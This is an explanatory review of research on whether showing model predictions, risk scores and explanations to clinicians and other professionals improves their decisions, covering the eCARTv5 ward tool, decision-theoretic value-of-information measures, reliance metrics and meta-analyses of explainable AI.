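# Presenting model information to decision makers: does it improve their decisions?

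## What is shown to decision makers, and what counts as a better decision?

Predictive models give information to professionals such as doctors, nurses, judges and social workers. They use recorded facts about a case to estimate something not yet known, such as whether a patient has pneumonia or will die within a month. In most of these settings, a professional reads the estimate and then makes the decision. The case for installing the model assumes that this decision will be better than the one the professional would have made without it. Researchers in medicine, psychology and computer science have tested that assumption many times, with mixed results.

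In a typical case, a doctor on a hospital ward opens the list of patients and sees one name in red, with a score of 97 out of 100 and a trend line that has climbed since the morning. Beside it is a list of the inputs that raised the score, with fast breathing and a growing need for oxygen at the top. Apart from that list, the screen resembles that of eCARTv5, a tool from the US company AgileMD that predicts whether a ward patient will die or move to intensive care within 24 hours. Innolitics' *eCARTv5 Clinical Deterioration Suite ("eCART")* (2024) reproduces AgileMD's filing with the US Food and Drug Administration, which describes how staff see the score, its trend, a colour for the risk category, and the odds that the patient will deteriorate in the next day.

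AgileMD scales the score by specificity, the share of readings not followed by death or transfer that fall below a given cut-off. A score of 97 therefore means that the patient's reading is higher than about 97% of those readings. A doctor could easily mistake it for a 97% chance of death or transfer. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) evaluates the tool on some 1.77 million past admissions to 21 hospitals. Death or transfer followed 14.2% of the scores at 97 or above, about one in seven. Across all scores, the rate was 1.3%, according to the filing.

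A patient whose name is shown in red has about eleven times the ordinary risk, but six times in seven the event does not happen. Suppose the doctor visits seven such patients and finds six stable. The visits were still a good decision if they took little time and the seventh patient needed help. One case can't show whether a decision was good, because the outcome depends too much on luck. Researchers therefore look at many cases together, and count a display as an improvement if people make better choices on average with it than without it.

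### What the screen can carry

The simplest display is the prediction alone, which is the model's output about one case, such as a diagnosis or a probability. A risk score is a numerical prediction that ranks cases by how likely an event is. A confidence figure gives the probability that the model's answer is right, as in "pneumonia, 80%". Its usefulness depends on calibration, which is how closely the stated confidence matches how often the model is right. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 100 patients a 14% risk of deteriorating, about 14 of them should deteriorate. A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. For example, halving a set of accurate probabilities would keep the patients in the same order but make every figure too low.

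An explanation is extra information about why the model made a particular prediction. In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) sorts explanations by the question a user might ask: why the model gave this answer, what would have to change for it to give a different one, or what other cases look like this one. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) generated three kinds of explanation for a ward model similar to eCARTv5. The examples of feature attribution, counterfactual and rule below are based on theirs, and the other examples are invented.

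| Explanation | What it adds to the prediction | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | How much each input raised or lowered the prediction | Extra oxygen, 26 hours after admission, raised the risk far more than the average input did |
| Heat map | Colour over the parts of an image or text that most affected the prediction | A red patch over the lower left lung on an X-ray |
| Similar-case explanation | Past cases that resemble the present one | Five earlier patients with much the same readings, and what became of them |
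| Counterfactual | A change in the inputs that would change the prediction | With slower breathing and pulse, less oxygen and higher blood pressure, the patient would leave the top 5% of risk |
| Rule | Conditions that are enough for the prediction, almost whatever the other inputs are | Raised lactate, extra oxygen, breathing rate above 20 and heart rate above 92 keep the patient in the top 5% |
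| Written reasoning | A text in which a language model gives grounds for its answer | A paragraph that argues for pneumonia over heart failure |

Feature attributions are especially easy to over-interpret. In *Machine Learning-Augmented Triage for Sepsis*, which reports on an intensive care model, one patient had a predicted mortality of 0.84, and SHAP, a common attribution method, assigned 0.31 of that to the ratio of two blood proteins. This does not show that a treatment to lower the ratio would lower the patient's risk of death, though a doctor might conclude that it does. *A Global and Local SHAP-Driven Interpretable Framework for Early Hospital Admission Prediction* warns that SHAP values describe what each input contributed to the prediction and do not identify causes. The credit can also shift between two inputs that rise and fall together.

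Displays also differ in whether they interrupt the reader. An alert is a message sent to a professional when a prediction crosses a set threshold. At Stanford Hospital, according to *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, software computed a deterioration score every 15 minutes and alerted the patient's nurse and physician once it reached 65 out of 100. The hospitals in *Multisite implementation of a workflow-integrated machine learning system* used a display that did not interrupt clinicians. For patients with suspected COVID-19, it showed a risk level from 1 to 10 at the top of the form on which emergency clinicians record whether a patient stays or goes home.

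A dashboard shows several measures of patients, cases or a professional's own performance on one screen. It often covers a whole group over months, so it is better suited to changing habits than to making decisions about one person.

Other documents describe the model as a whole. In its registry entry for the ward tool, *eCARTv5 Clinical Deterioration Suite*, the vendor AgileMD lists the intended users and accuracy figures and warns that the tool is not cleared for children, intensive care or outpatient clinics. Such a document is mainly for people who have to choose or approve a tool, and it contains nothing about the patient in the red row.

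### From the screen to the patient

These displays help only if the professional notices them, understands them, changes a belief because of them, and changes a choice because of that belief. The professional must then be able to carry out the new choice, and the new action must lead to a better result than the old one. *Assessing Technology Success and Failure Using Information Value Chain Theory* (Coiera, 2019) describes a similar sequence and warns against assuming that success at one step leads to success at the next.

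The first step fails more easily than designers might expect. In *Usability of data integration and visualization software for multidisciplinary pediatric intensive care*, six of seven physicians did not know that their display included an indicator of the risk of inadequate oxygen delivery. Understanding fails when a doctor misreads 97 as a percentage. Beliefs don't change when the reader distrusts the source or already holds the same view. In the intensive care study, one physician rejected the indicator because it had no known formula, and another objected that it only confirmed what was already obvious.

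A display can also change a doctor's belief without changing the doctor's choice. If a doctor would call the intensive care team at a 30% risk, a display that raises the doctor's estimate from 10% to 14% won't lead to a call. Even when the choice does change, the patient may not benefit, because the intensive care unit may have no free bed or the action may come too late. Churpek and colleagues found that, at the high-risk threshold, eCARTv5's warning came a median of five hours before the event, but for about a quarter of the events there was almost no time between the two.

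Coiera quantifies the sequence using a case from cardiac rehabilitation, where clinical teams received regular feedback on eighteen indicators of the quality of their own care. The teams viewed 1,000 indicator values, of which 614 pointed to a problem. They chose 379 of these for action and acted on 31. Coiera counts no change in patients' outcomes. The main loss came after the decision, when the teams carried out only 8% of their plans, so Coiera argues that a better tool would have made no difference. The teams needed resources and leadership to act on what they had already read and accepted.

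A display can succeed without improving patients' health. Coiera gives the example of a video link that saves patients a trip to the doctor, which succeeds if their health is no worse. Similarly, a display would succeed if it helped a radiologist reach the same diagnosis in half the time. But if a hospital buys a tool to save lives, how often staff open it is a poor measure of its success.

### Four measures that are easy to confuse

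Studies of these displays measure four different things, and a headline such as "explanations help doctors" could refer to any of them.

Attitude is what professionals think of the tool, chiefly their trust in it and satisfaction with it, measured by questionnaire. Reliance is how far a person's decision follows the model's advice. Researchers count how often the two agree, or how often people switch to the model's answer after seeing it. For doses and other quantities, they can compute the weight a person gives to the advice. For example, if a doctor plans 10 mg, sees a recommendation of 20 mg and settles on 15 mg, the weight is 0.5 because the doctor moved half the distance to the recommendation. Decision quality is how well the choice matches a reference answer, usually reported as the percentage of correct decisions. The final outcome is what happens to the patient, the defendant or the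 child.

Few studies cover enough of this range to show how the parts connect. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each. Of these, 33 measured performance, 20 measured attitudes and 18 measured actions such as accepting advice, but only five measured all three. If a study measures only performance and finds no improvement, a reader can't tell whether the clinicians ignored good advice or followed bad advice. In the study by Brown and colleagues, 39 nurses and physicians rated their trust and understanding, and after each explanation they could re-rank the five signs that mattered most in the case. These responses show their attitudes and something of their beliefs, but the participants never had to decide what to do for a patient.

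Two people can follow a model's advice equally often and still differ in how many decisions they get right. Suppose a model gives yes-or-no advice on 100 cases and is right in 80. One doctor follows it in 64 of the 80 cases where it is right and in 16 of the 20 where it is wrong. Another follows it in 76 of the right cases and 4 of the wrong ones. Both follow the advice 80 times, but the first doctor decides 68 cases correctly, which is worse than the model alone, and the second decides 92 correctly.

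The second doctor shows appropriate reliance, which means following the advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking, even when it is wrong. It need not come from laziness, since someone who has seen a tool give good advice for months has a reason to check it less, and then misses the rare error. For the same reason, Jackson and colleagues advise researchers to stop treating more trust as the goal. A display that makes people trust the model more will improve their decisions where the model is usually better than they are, but can worsen their decisions where it is not.

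A better decision does not always lead to a better outcome, and radiology has a scheme that assesses the two separately. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, applied its six levels to 173 products on the European market. The first two levels cover the software alone, including its accuracy. The third covers its effect on the radiologist's diagnosis, the fourth its effect on treatment, the fifth the patient's health and the sixth the cost to society. By March 2023, 31% of the products had a published study at the third level or above, and the rest had none that examined the software's effect on anyone's decisions.

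These concerns are older than machine learning. Pilots and power station operators worked with automated systems and crowded instrument panels decades before hospitals bought risk scores, and the field of human factors, which studies how people work with machines, developed partly from research on such work. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a panel light went out when the control system signaled a valve to close. Operators thought the valve had closed, but it stayed open and coolant escaped. The term "automation bias" came from research on airline cockpits in the 1990s, and Jackson and colleagues take their idea of appropriate trust from Lee and See's 2004 review of trust in automation generally. For the form of displays, Haag draws on Vessey's 1991 theory of cognitive fit, which holds that people solve problems better when the form of the information suits the task. For example,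 a trend line is better for judging whether a patient is getting worse, and a table is better for finding the exact value of the last blood pressure reading.

### Reader studies and live trials

Most experiments on displays are reader studies, in which researchers give professionals written cases or stored images with known answers and compare their judgements with and without the display. This gives researchers close control, since they can have a hundred doctors judge the same case and can plant wrong predictions to see who catches them. In 12 of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, the "model" was advice that the researchers had controlled. But doctors in a reader study have no other patients waiting, their mistakes harm nobody, and they may see far more errors or disease in an hour than in a month of practice. Reader studies also can't measure patient outcomes, because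 nobody is treated based on the doctors' answers.

A live trial tests the display in routine care with real patients. *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* sets out a protocol for one. On some hospital units, nurses and physicians see an extra column in the patient list, with a coloured icon for each patient's risk of deterioration. The comparison units do not have the column, and staff there who add it by hand see only grey. Assigning whole units to each group, instead of individual patients, helps keep nurses who have learned from the risk score out of the comparison group.

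Live trials have their own weakness because they usually test the display together with other changes. The CONCERN column comes with about half an hour of training, and the Stanford alert prompted staff to hold a joint discussion with a checklist. If fewer patients die, it may be unclear whether the displayed number or the discussion was responsible. A system that succeeds in one hospital may also fail in another, so *Radiology AI Deployment and Assessment Rubric (RADAR)* adds a seventh level to the radiology ladder, the value of a system in the place that uses it. Only two of the 45 studies in the review by Jackson and colleagues took place in live care, so most of its evidence on why one display works better than another comes from people who were not treating patients at the time.

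## How can the worth of a display be measured?

If doctors' decisions improve by two points after a hospital installs a risk score, the gain alone doesn't show how much more the score could have helped. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, provides a scale by comparing people with an ideal reasoner who faces the same task. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023) developed this comparison for charts and forecasts in *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) extended it to explanations of a model's predictions in *Explanations are a Means to an End*. They argue that an explanation should be valued by how much it improves decisions, regardless of how faithful it is to the model or how easy it is to read.

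### A biopsy decision

The first step is to describe the decision in four parts. Guo, Ustun and Hullman use the example of a doctor deciding whether to biopsy a patient. The state is the unknown fact that matters to the decision, here whether the patient has the disease. The actions are to biopsy or not. The utility is a number for each combination of action and state. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, while not doing a biopsy scores a fixed amount in between, here 0.5. The signal is whatever the doctor sees before choosing, such as the patient's record, a prediction or an explanation.

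Suppose that 30% of patients are ill (the patient numbers are invented) and that the doctor knows this rate but nothing about any individual patient. Ordering a biopsy for everyone earns 0.3 per patient on average, and ordering none earns 0.5, so the best average result without a signal is 0.5.

Now the hospital adds a risk score. It puts 25% of patients at 80% risk and the rest at 13.3%, so the overall risk is still 30%. In the high-risk group, a biopsy earns 0.8 on average, more than the 0.5 for leaving the patient alone. In the low-risk group, it earns only 0.133. The ideal reasoner therefore biopsies only the high-risk patients and earns 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.575 on average. The value of information is the increase over the 0.5 earned without the score, which is 0.075. Nobody relying on this score alone can gain more from it on average.

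In symbols, the best average result with a signal V is

R(V) = average over v of [ max over a of E( u(a, s) | v ) ]

For each value v of the signal, the ideal reasoner works out the chance of each state s and picks the action a with the highest expected utility u. R(V) is the average of that expected utility over all the values. R(∅) is the highest expected utility without any signal, and the value of information is R(V) − R(∅).

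Real clinicians may fall well short of the ideal. If they biopsy only half of the high-risk patients, they earn 0.5375, which captures half of the available gain. If they also biopsy 20% of the low-risk patients, they earn 0.4825, which is worse than having no display and biopsying no one. Those extra biopsies go to 15% of all patients and earn an average of 0.133 each, compared with 0.5 for doing nothing.

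A score can also be informative without improving decisions. Suppose that it splits patients evenly into a group at 40% risk of illness and a group at 20%. A statistical test would detect this difference. But a biopsy is worthwhile only above 50% risk, so the ideal reasoner biopsies neither group, just as without the score.

The 50% threshold follows from the utilities in this example, where a needless biopsy does as much harm as a useful one does good. A doctor who thinks that missing the disease is nine times as bad as a needless biopsy would act at 10% risk. Even the low-risk patients under the better score have a 13.3% risk, so that doctor would biopsy everyone. The better score would then also be worth nothing.

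A display sometimes leaves out the useful part of the information. In an example from Wu and colleagues, someone decides each evening whether to salt a parking lot. Salting on a night without frost loses 10 points, and not salting on a night with frost loses 100. The expected low is always 5°C, but the uncertainty around it varies, so the chance of frost ranges from 0.6% to 15.9%. A display of the expected temperature alone looks the same every night, so it is worth nothing. If the display also shows the uncertainty, an ideal reasoner can salt on the riskier nights and cut the average loss from about 8.0 points to 5.7.

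### From possible gains to actual gains

Guo, Ustun and Hullman apply this arithmetic to explanations and define three quantities. In the table, X stands for all the recorded facts of the case, A for the decisions people make before they get the explanation, and B for the average utility real people achieve.

| Quantity | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical value | R(X) − R(∅) | What an ideal reasoner gains from the facts of each case, compared with treating every case alike |
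| Human-complementary value | R(X) − R(A) | What the facts could still add to the information already present in people's decisions |
| Behavioural value | B(with explanation) − B(without) | What people actually gain or lose when they get the explanation |

The theoretical value is the same for every explanation, since its formula has no term for the explanation. Researchers can use it to check the task before they recruit participants. If the ideal reasoner does barely better with the facts of the case than with a fixed policy, an experiment on that task can't show much benefit from any explanation. To compare explanations, researchers can give the ideal reasoner each explanation Z alone and compute R(Z) − R(∅).

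To calculate the human-complementary value, the researcher gives the ideal reasoner people's earlier decisions as another signal. The ideal reasoner corrects for habits such as ordering too many biopsies, so R(A) reflects what people have noticed about their cases, however badly they act on it. The formula in the table also assumes that X includes everything people know, but a doctor may see that a patient looks pale when the record does not mention it. To test for such private knowledge, the researcher checks whether the ideal reasoner does better with both X and A than with X alone, and if so uses the higher figure as the ceiling.

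The behavioural value comes from an experiment that assigns the explanation to some people at random. It can be negative, and it can exceed the theoretical value if people without the explanation do worse than the best fixed policy. Guo, Ustun and Hullman treat that as a sign of a poorly designed task, because just telling people how common the disease is would have helped them.

These figures can differ widely, as the biopsy example shows. Suppose that doctors already recognise half of the high-risk patients on examination and biopsy only those patients. They earn 0.5375 unaided. The facts behind the score have a theoretical value of 0.075, but these doctors could gain at most 0.0375 from them. If the display leads them to biopsy three quarters of the high-risk group, they earn about 0.556, so the behavioural value is about 0.019. A vendor could truthfully quote 0.075, four times what the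 hospital would gain.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman also ran the calculation on real chest X-rays and hospital records, using blood tests to determine who had heart trouble. The theoretical value was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the baseline. Similar-case explanations carried more information on their own than SHAP and LIME attributions, but all carried far less than the full record. No doctors took part. The researchers generated the "human" decisions by applying a rule to old radiology reports, so the exercise shows how to compute the quantities but gives no evidence about how doctors respond.

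### Why an ideal reasoner needs no explanation

The paper proves that an explanation computed from the case and the prediction does not help an ideal reasoner who already has both. In symbols, R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ), where X is the case, Ŷ is the prediction, Z is the explanation, and R is how well an ideal reasoner can do with the information in parentheses.

The software computes an explanation from the patient's record and the prediction. If two patients have identical records and predictions, it produces the same explanation for both, even if one is ill and the other healthy, so the explanation can't help anyone tell them apart. An ideal reasoner who has already worked out the chance of disease from the record and the prediction will therefore keep the same estimate and choose the same action after reading the explanation. The formal proof relies on a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell,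 which implies that a signal derived from another without looking at the state (here, whether the patient is ill) is never worth more than the original.

For the same reason, if the record contains every input to the model, an ideal reasoner who has the record gains nothing from the prediction either. Unlike a doctor, the ideal reasoner knows the true chance of disease for every possible combination of readings and computes without effort.

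The proof depends on assumptions that often fail on a ward. It assumes that the reader has seen all of the model's inputs. A doctor who sees "80% risk" and then a list headed by a raised lactate level may not have known about the lactate, so the list can add new information about the patient. The proof also assumes that the reader knows how often each pattern of readings goes with disease. A doctor who doesn't know this can learn from seeing five similar patients and their outcomes. The calculation also leaves out time, so it gives no value to an explanation that helps a doctor reach the same answer in half a minute instead of five minutes.

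In an appendix, Guo, Ustun and Hullman describe how explanations could help people who reason imperfectly. Some people perceive the facts imprecisely, perhaps because the record is too long to take in, and an attribution could direct them to the reading that matters. Others understand the facts but choose erratically. They could compare the explanation with their own idea of the disease, judge from the match how likely the prediction is to be right, and use that to decide whether to follow it. But someone who knows nothing about the disease or the model could not judge the prediction or the explanation, and would need something more direct, such as the probability that the prediction is correct.

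If this is right, a designer who adds an explanation assumes that people have a particular shortcoming and that the explanation will remedy it, and either assumption could be wrong.

### Two experiments re-examined

Guo, Ustun and Hullman tested their approach on data from two well-known experiments with opposite results. In one, *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018), online workers tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Each condition had 80 workers, who each judged 20 reviews and earned a bonus for every correct answer. The model was right about 87% of the time, while workers without help were right 51.1% of the time, which is close to guessing.

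In the reanalysis, a heat map over the ten words with the most weight in the model raised accuracy by 10 percentage points compared with the prediction alone (95% interval 7 to 13). Two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake, raised it by 8 points (4 to 11). A heat map over ten words picked at random raised it by 7 points (3 to 10).

The random heat map contained nothing about why the model had made its prediction, yet it produced most of the benefit, so it is hard to credit the gains to better understanding. More likely, the coloured words made workers more willing to accept the model's answer, which was a good policy for people who were otherwise guessing. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) summarises Lai and Tan's results on acceptance, which fit this account. Workers accepted the model's answers least often when they saw the prediction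 alone, more often with a random heat map, and more often still with a real one. A plain statement of the model's accuracy increased acceptance the most.

The workers would have done even better by accepting every answer. A table in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists accuracy on this task as 74.6% for workers with the model's help and 87.0% for the model alone. Bansal and colleagues point out that earlier studies reporting benefits from explanations had mostly used models far better than their users. For their own experiments with 1,626 participants, they chose cases on which the model was about as accurate as people were. Participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered law school admission questions. The comparison group saw the model's answer and its confidence.

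In the reanalysis, four kinds of explanation changed accuracy on the beer and book reviews by between −2 and +1 percentage points. Guo, Ustun and Hullman argue that a researcher could have foreseen this. Apart from one kind of explanation for the book reviews, the explanations contained almost no useful information that was missing from people's own decisions. In the hotel task, workers' unaided judgements captured only about a fifth of the theoretical value, so help could have improved them a great deal.

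The argument is plausible, but it was made after both results were known. In the hotel task, a random heat map also did nearly as well as a real one, so human-complementary value does not explain why people improve. A new experiment by Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), reported in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, gives stronger support. Online workers received models that differed in how much they added to the workers' own judgements, and they improved more with the models that added more. They also improved more when a standard SHAP explanation came with a second one, which showed how each input affected the information they were missing.

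### What accuracy hides

As the random heat map illustrates, accuracy can rise because people have become better at spotting the model's mistakes or because they follow the model more often without thinking. Researchers therefore measure reliance as well. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure whether people relied on a model appropriately. Sixteen of them used accuracy, which was still the most common measure.

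Suppose that a model is right in 80 of 100 cases with two possible answers, and two groups of readers use it.

| | Cautious readers | Trusting readers |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 85% (68 of 80) | 90% (72 of 80) |
| Wrong advice followed | 50% (10 of 20) | 70% (14 of 20) |
| Right advice rejected | 12 cases | 8 cases |
| Wrong advice rejected | 10 cases | 6 cases |
| Final accuracy | 78% | 78% |

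A study that reported only accuracy would find no difference between these groups, but the cautious readers err mostly by rejecting good advice and the trusting readers by accepting bad advice. A warning to check the model more carefully might help the trusting readers and make the cautious ones worse. Both groups also do slightly worse than the model alone. Final accuracy equals the model's accuracy plus the mistakes people correct minus the right answers they overturn, which is 80 + 10 − 12 = 78 for the cautious readers and 80 + 6 − 8 = 78 for the trusting ones.

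*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) shows how the accuracy of people's final decisions relates to how often they follow a model. If the model is right 70% of the time and people follow it 70% of the time, their accuracy can be anywhere from 40% to 100%, depending on which advice they follow. The paper's formulas also give the accuracy of people who follow the model at a given rate but can't tell good advice from bad. At the overall rates in the table, 78% for the cautious readers and 86% for the trusting ones, that accuracy would be about 67% and 72%. Telling good advice from bad therefore adds 11 points to the cautious readers' accuracy and only 6 to the trusting readers'.

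People often agree with a model they have ignored, so the agreement rate can overstate how much they rely on it. Suppose that a doctor makes a first judgement on 100 cases and agrees with the model in 70 of them. After seeing the model's answers, the doctor switches to them in 15 of the other 30. The agreement rate is then 85%, but the switch rate, which counts only the cases where the two disagreed at first, is 50%. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that cases of initial agreement give no information about reliance.

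Researchers have to record people's first judgements to compute a switch rate, and 20 of the 22 studies in the review used designs with more than one step. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people may stick to an answer they have already given, and that in many real workplaces people never give one before they see the model's advice. A switch rate from the laboratory may therefore be too low for a hospital ward where staff see the score from the start.

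When a decision is a quantity, such as a dose or price, the weight on advice measures how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the advice, as a share of the distance between the two. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) used it because it separates someone who moved a long way to reach the model's figure from someone who started next to it, even though both end up equally close to that figure. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) warns that the measure is unreliable when the advice is near the first estimate. For example, a doctor who plans 10 mg, sees a recommendation of 10.5 mg and settles on 12 mg has a weight of 4, though the advice may have had nothing to do with the change.

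Studies also use the same name for different measures. Suppose the doctor who switched in 15 of 30 disagreements did so in 5 of the 10 where the model was wrong. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) defines over-reliance as the share of the model's wrong answers that people switch to, which gives 50%. Raees and Papangelis list a definition that divides the same 5 cases by all 30 disagreements, which gives 17%. Readers therefore have to check the denominators before comparing over-reliance figures across studies. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) uses "appropriate reliance" to mean accuracy.

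Any measure that classifies reliance by whether the advice turned out to be right can count a good decision as a mistake. Suppose that when a doctor and a model disagree about a certain kind of case, the model is right three times in four, and nothing on the screen shows when it is wrong. The doctor's best choice is to follow the model every time, but the usual measures would count a quarter of those choices as over-reliance. In their 2024 framework, Guo and colleagues therefore compare people with an ideal reasoner who has the same information and also doesn't know the answer in advance.

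Their method splits the shortfall into two losses. Reliance loss comes from following the model too often or too rarely overall. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. To separate them, the researchers compute how well an ideal reasoner would do if forced to follow the model exactly as often as people did. They applied this method to the law school questions from Bansal and colleagues' experiment and found that participants followed the model more often than the ideal reasoner would have. This caused little of their loss, most of which came from following the model on the wrong questions. The reanalysis suggests that participants needed help telling which answers to doubt, whereas Bansal and colleagues' suspicion of over-reliance might lead a designer to make people more sceptical in general.

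### When utilities or the truth are unknown

This approach needs utilities that hospitals haven't agreed on, such as 0.5 for leaving a patient alone, and doctors may reasonably weigh a missed disease differently in a young patient and an old one. Guo, Ustun and Hullman respond that a researcher can repeat the analysis over many possible utilities. For a choice between two actions, each set of utilities corresponds to a threshold of risk above which it is worth acting. They show that if one signal is worth at least as much as another at every threshold, it is worth at least as much for any decision about the same unknown fact.

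The table illustrates this with the value of each of the two biopsy scores from earlier at different thresholds, with the utility of leaving a patient alone set equal to the threshold.

| Risk at which a biopsy becomes worthwhile | Score with groups at 80% and 13.3% | Score with groups at 40% and 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.05 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.125 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.075 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.025 | 0 |
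| 90% | 0 | 0 |

The score with groups at 80% and 13.3% is never worth less than the other, so a hospital could prefer it without specifying its utilities. If each score were better at some thresholds, the hospital would have to decide which thresholds mattered.

The reply works less well for deciding whether a score is worth having at all. The lowest value over all thresholds, which Guo, Ustun and Hullman suggest as a cautious estimate, is zero even for a very good score, because at a low enough threshold everyone should have a biopsy whatever the score, and at a high enough one nobody should. Asking doctors which thresholds they could defend would be more useful. If they agreed only that the right threshold was between 20% and 60%, the better score would be worth at least 0.05 to them.

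The ceiling is also an estimate. When each case is a long text or an image, no two cases are alike, so a computer that looks for the best action in each one will memorise the answers and appear perfect. Guo, Ustun and Hullman avoid this by grouping similar cases and checking the result on held-out data. But grouping discards detail, and a person who sees the full case might use that detail to beat the estimated ceiling. The researchers acknowledge this and advise experimenters to show participants the same simplified cases used in the calculation.

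This method requires a definable state and past cases in which that state is known, so it is less useful when the truth is unknown. Patients who don't have a biopsy, for example, often never get a confirmed diagnosis. The biopsy utilities partly avoid this problem. Not doing a biopsy scores 0.5 whether or not the patient is ill, so a hospital can score its doctors' decisions from the biopsy results alone. It could then measure behavioural value by giving the display to some doctors at random. But to know how much better those doctors could have done, it would need the true rate of disease among the patients who didn't have a biopsy, which would mean testing a sample of them or following them until their illness could be confirmed or ruled out.

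## Do explanations improve decisions beyond the prediction alone?

To find out what an explanation adds, researchers have to compare people who see a prediction and its explanation with people who see only the prediction. Suppose radiologists read 70% of a set of X-rays correctly without help, 80% when they see a model's diagnosis, and 81% when they also see a heat map explaining it. The diagnosis accounts for ten points of the improvement and the heat map for one, but a vendor could truthfully advertise that its explained diagnoses raise accuracy by 11 points.

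Many experiments can't be used to compare decisions made with an explanation to decisions made with the prediction alone. For a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of many studies, Haag had to discard 82 reports because they had no control group.

### What the pooled experiments show

Haag's meta-analysis covers 33 studies from 27 articles. In all of them, participants' decisions were either right or wrong, and each participant saw only one kind of display. Some tasks were much harder than others, so Haag converted the results to standardised mean differences, which are the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average).

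People who saw predictions with explanations did considerably better than people who had no help, by 0.52 (95% interval 0.28 to 0.76; 4,589 participants). They did better than people who saw the prediction alone by only 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16; 7,706 participants).

An effect of 0.09 is small. Suppose people who see only predictions get 75% of cases right on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points, so that about two thirds of them score between 65% and 85%. An effect of 0.09 would raise the average to 75.9%, or about one more correct decision in every 110, while an effect of 0.52 would raise it to 80.2%. With an effect of 0.09, a randomly chosen person who saw explanations would outscore a randomly chosen person who saw only predictions about 52 or 53 times in 100, compared with 50 if explanations made no difference. A study would need more than 1,900 people in each group to have an 80%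 chance of detecting an effect this small.

One more correct decision in 110 could still matter in a national screening programme if the gain was real and did not slow the readers down. Haag's breakdown of the studies gives some reason to doubt that the gain is real.

| What explanations add to predictions | Standardised mean difference | Statistically different from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.09 | Yes |
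| Studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 | No |
| Studies with some concerns about bias | 0.11 | Yes |
| Studies with a high risk of bias | 0.28 | Yes |
| Feature attributions, including heat maps | 0.11 | Yes |
| Similar-case explanations | 0.07 | No |
| Counterfactuals and rules | −0.02 | No |

Risk of bias refers to features of a study that can distort its result, such as an unclear method of assigning people to groups or the removal of participants after assignment. The studies with the most such problems reported the largest benefits. When Haag left out the high-risk studies, the average fell to 0.07, with an interval that included zero (−0.01 to 0.15). In the comparison with no help, the low-risk studies reported a larger gain than those with some concerns (0.62 against 0.37), though that difference could be due to chance. The benefit of having a prediction with an explanation therefore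 seems well supported, while the estimated extra benefit of the explanation depends partly on studies with a high risk of bias.

Haag found no significant difference between types of explanation, but this doesn't show that they all work equally well. The interval for counterfactuals runs from −0.26 to 0.21, so they could do moderate harm or moderate good.

An earlier meta-analysis, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer et al., 2022), reached a similar conclusion. It found that people did better with explained predictions than without help, but it found no effect of explanations beyond that of predictions alone. It covered only nine articles, whereas Haag had three times as many, enough to detect a small effect statistically.

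*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) used a stricter test, comparing people who had a model's help with whichever did better alone, the person or the model. It pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers. People with a model's help did better than people alone, by an effect size of 0.64, but worse than the better of the two, by 0.23. Neither result differed significantly between experiments with and without explanations. This is weaker evidence about explanations than Haag's, because those experiments also differed in their tasks, models and participants.

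The results did depend on whether people or the model were better at the task alone. Where people were better, the combination did better than both, but where the model was better, adding a person made the results worse than the model's own. Vaccaro and colleagues give an example from a team that ran the same experiment on several tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the model 73%, and people with the model 69%. On photographs of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the model 73%, and people with the model 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the model. If so, the people who most need help are also the hardest to help with explanations, because they know too little about the task to tell a sound explanation from a poor one.

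Most participants in these experiments were not doctors. Jackson and colleagues reviewed clinical studies and found 13 that tested whether explanations changed clinicians' performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found that clinicians did worse. This count doesn't account for the size of each study or effect. The 45 studies in the whole review had a median of 86 participants, far too few to detect a difference of 0.09 between two groups. Studies in which every clinician uses both displays need fewer people, but would still usually need hundreds. The six studies that found no effect could therefore have missed a small benefit or a small harm.

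The results in the review may conflict because explanations make every answer more convincing, whether it is right or wrong. In two studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept correct advice, and in three they lowered performance when the model was wrong, because clinicians accepted more of its mistakes. One study found both effects.

### Whether clinicians know what helps them

Designers often choose between displays by asking professionals which one they prefer. This would be sensible if people preferred the displays that improved their decisions. Several experiments measured preference along with either decision quality or some indication of how people behaved.

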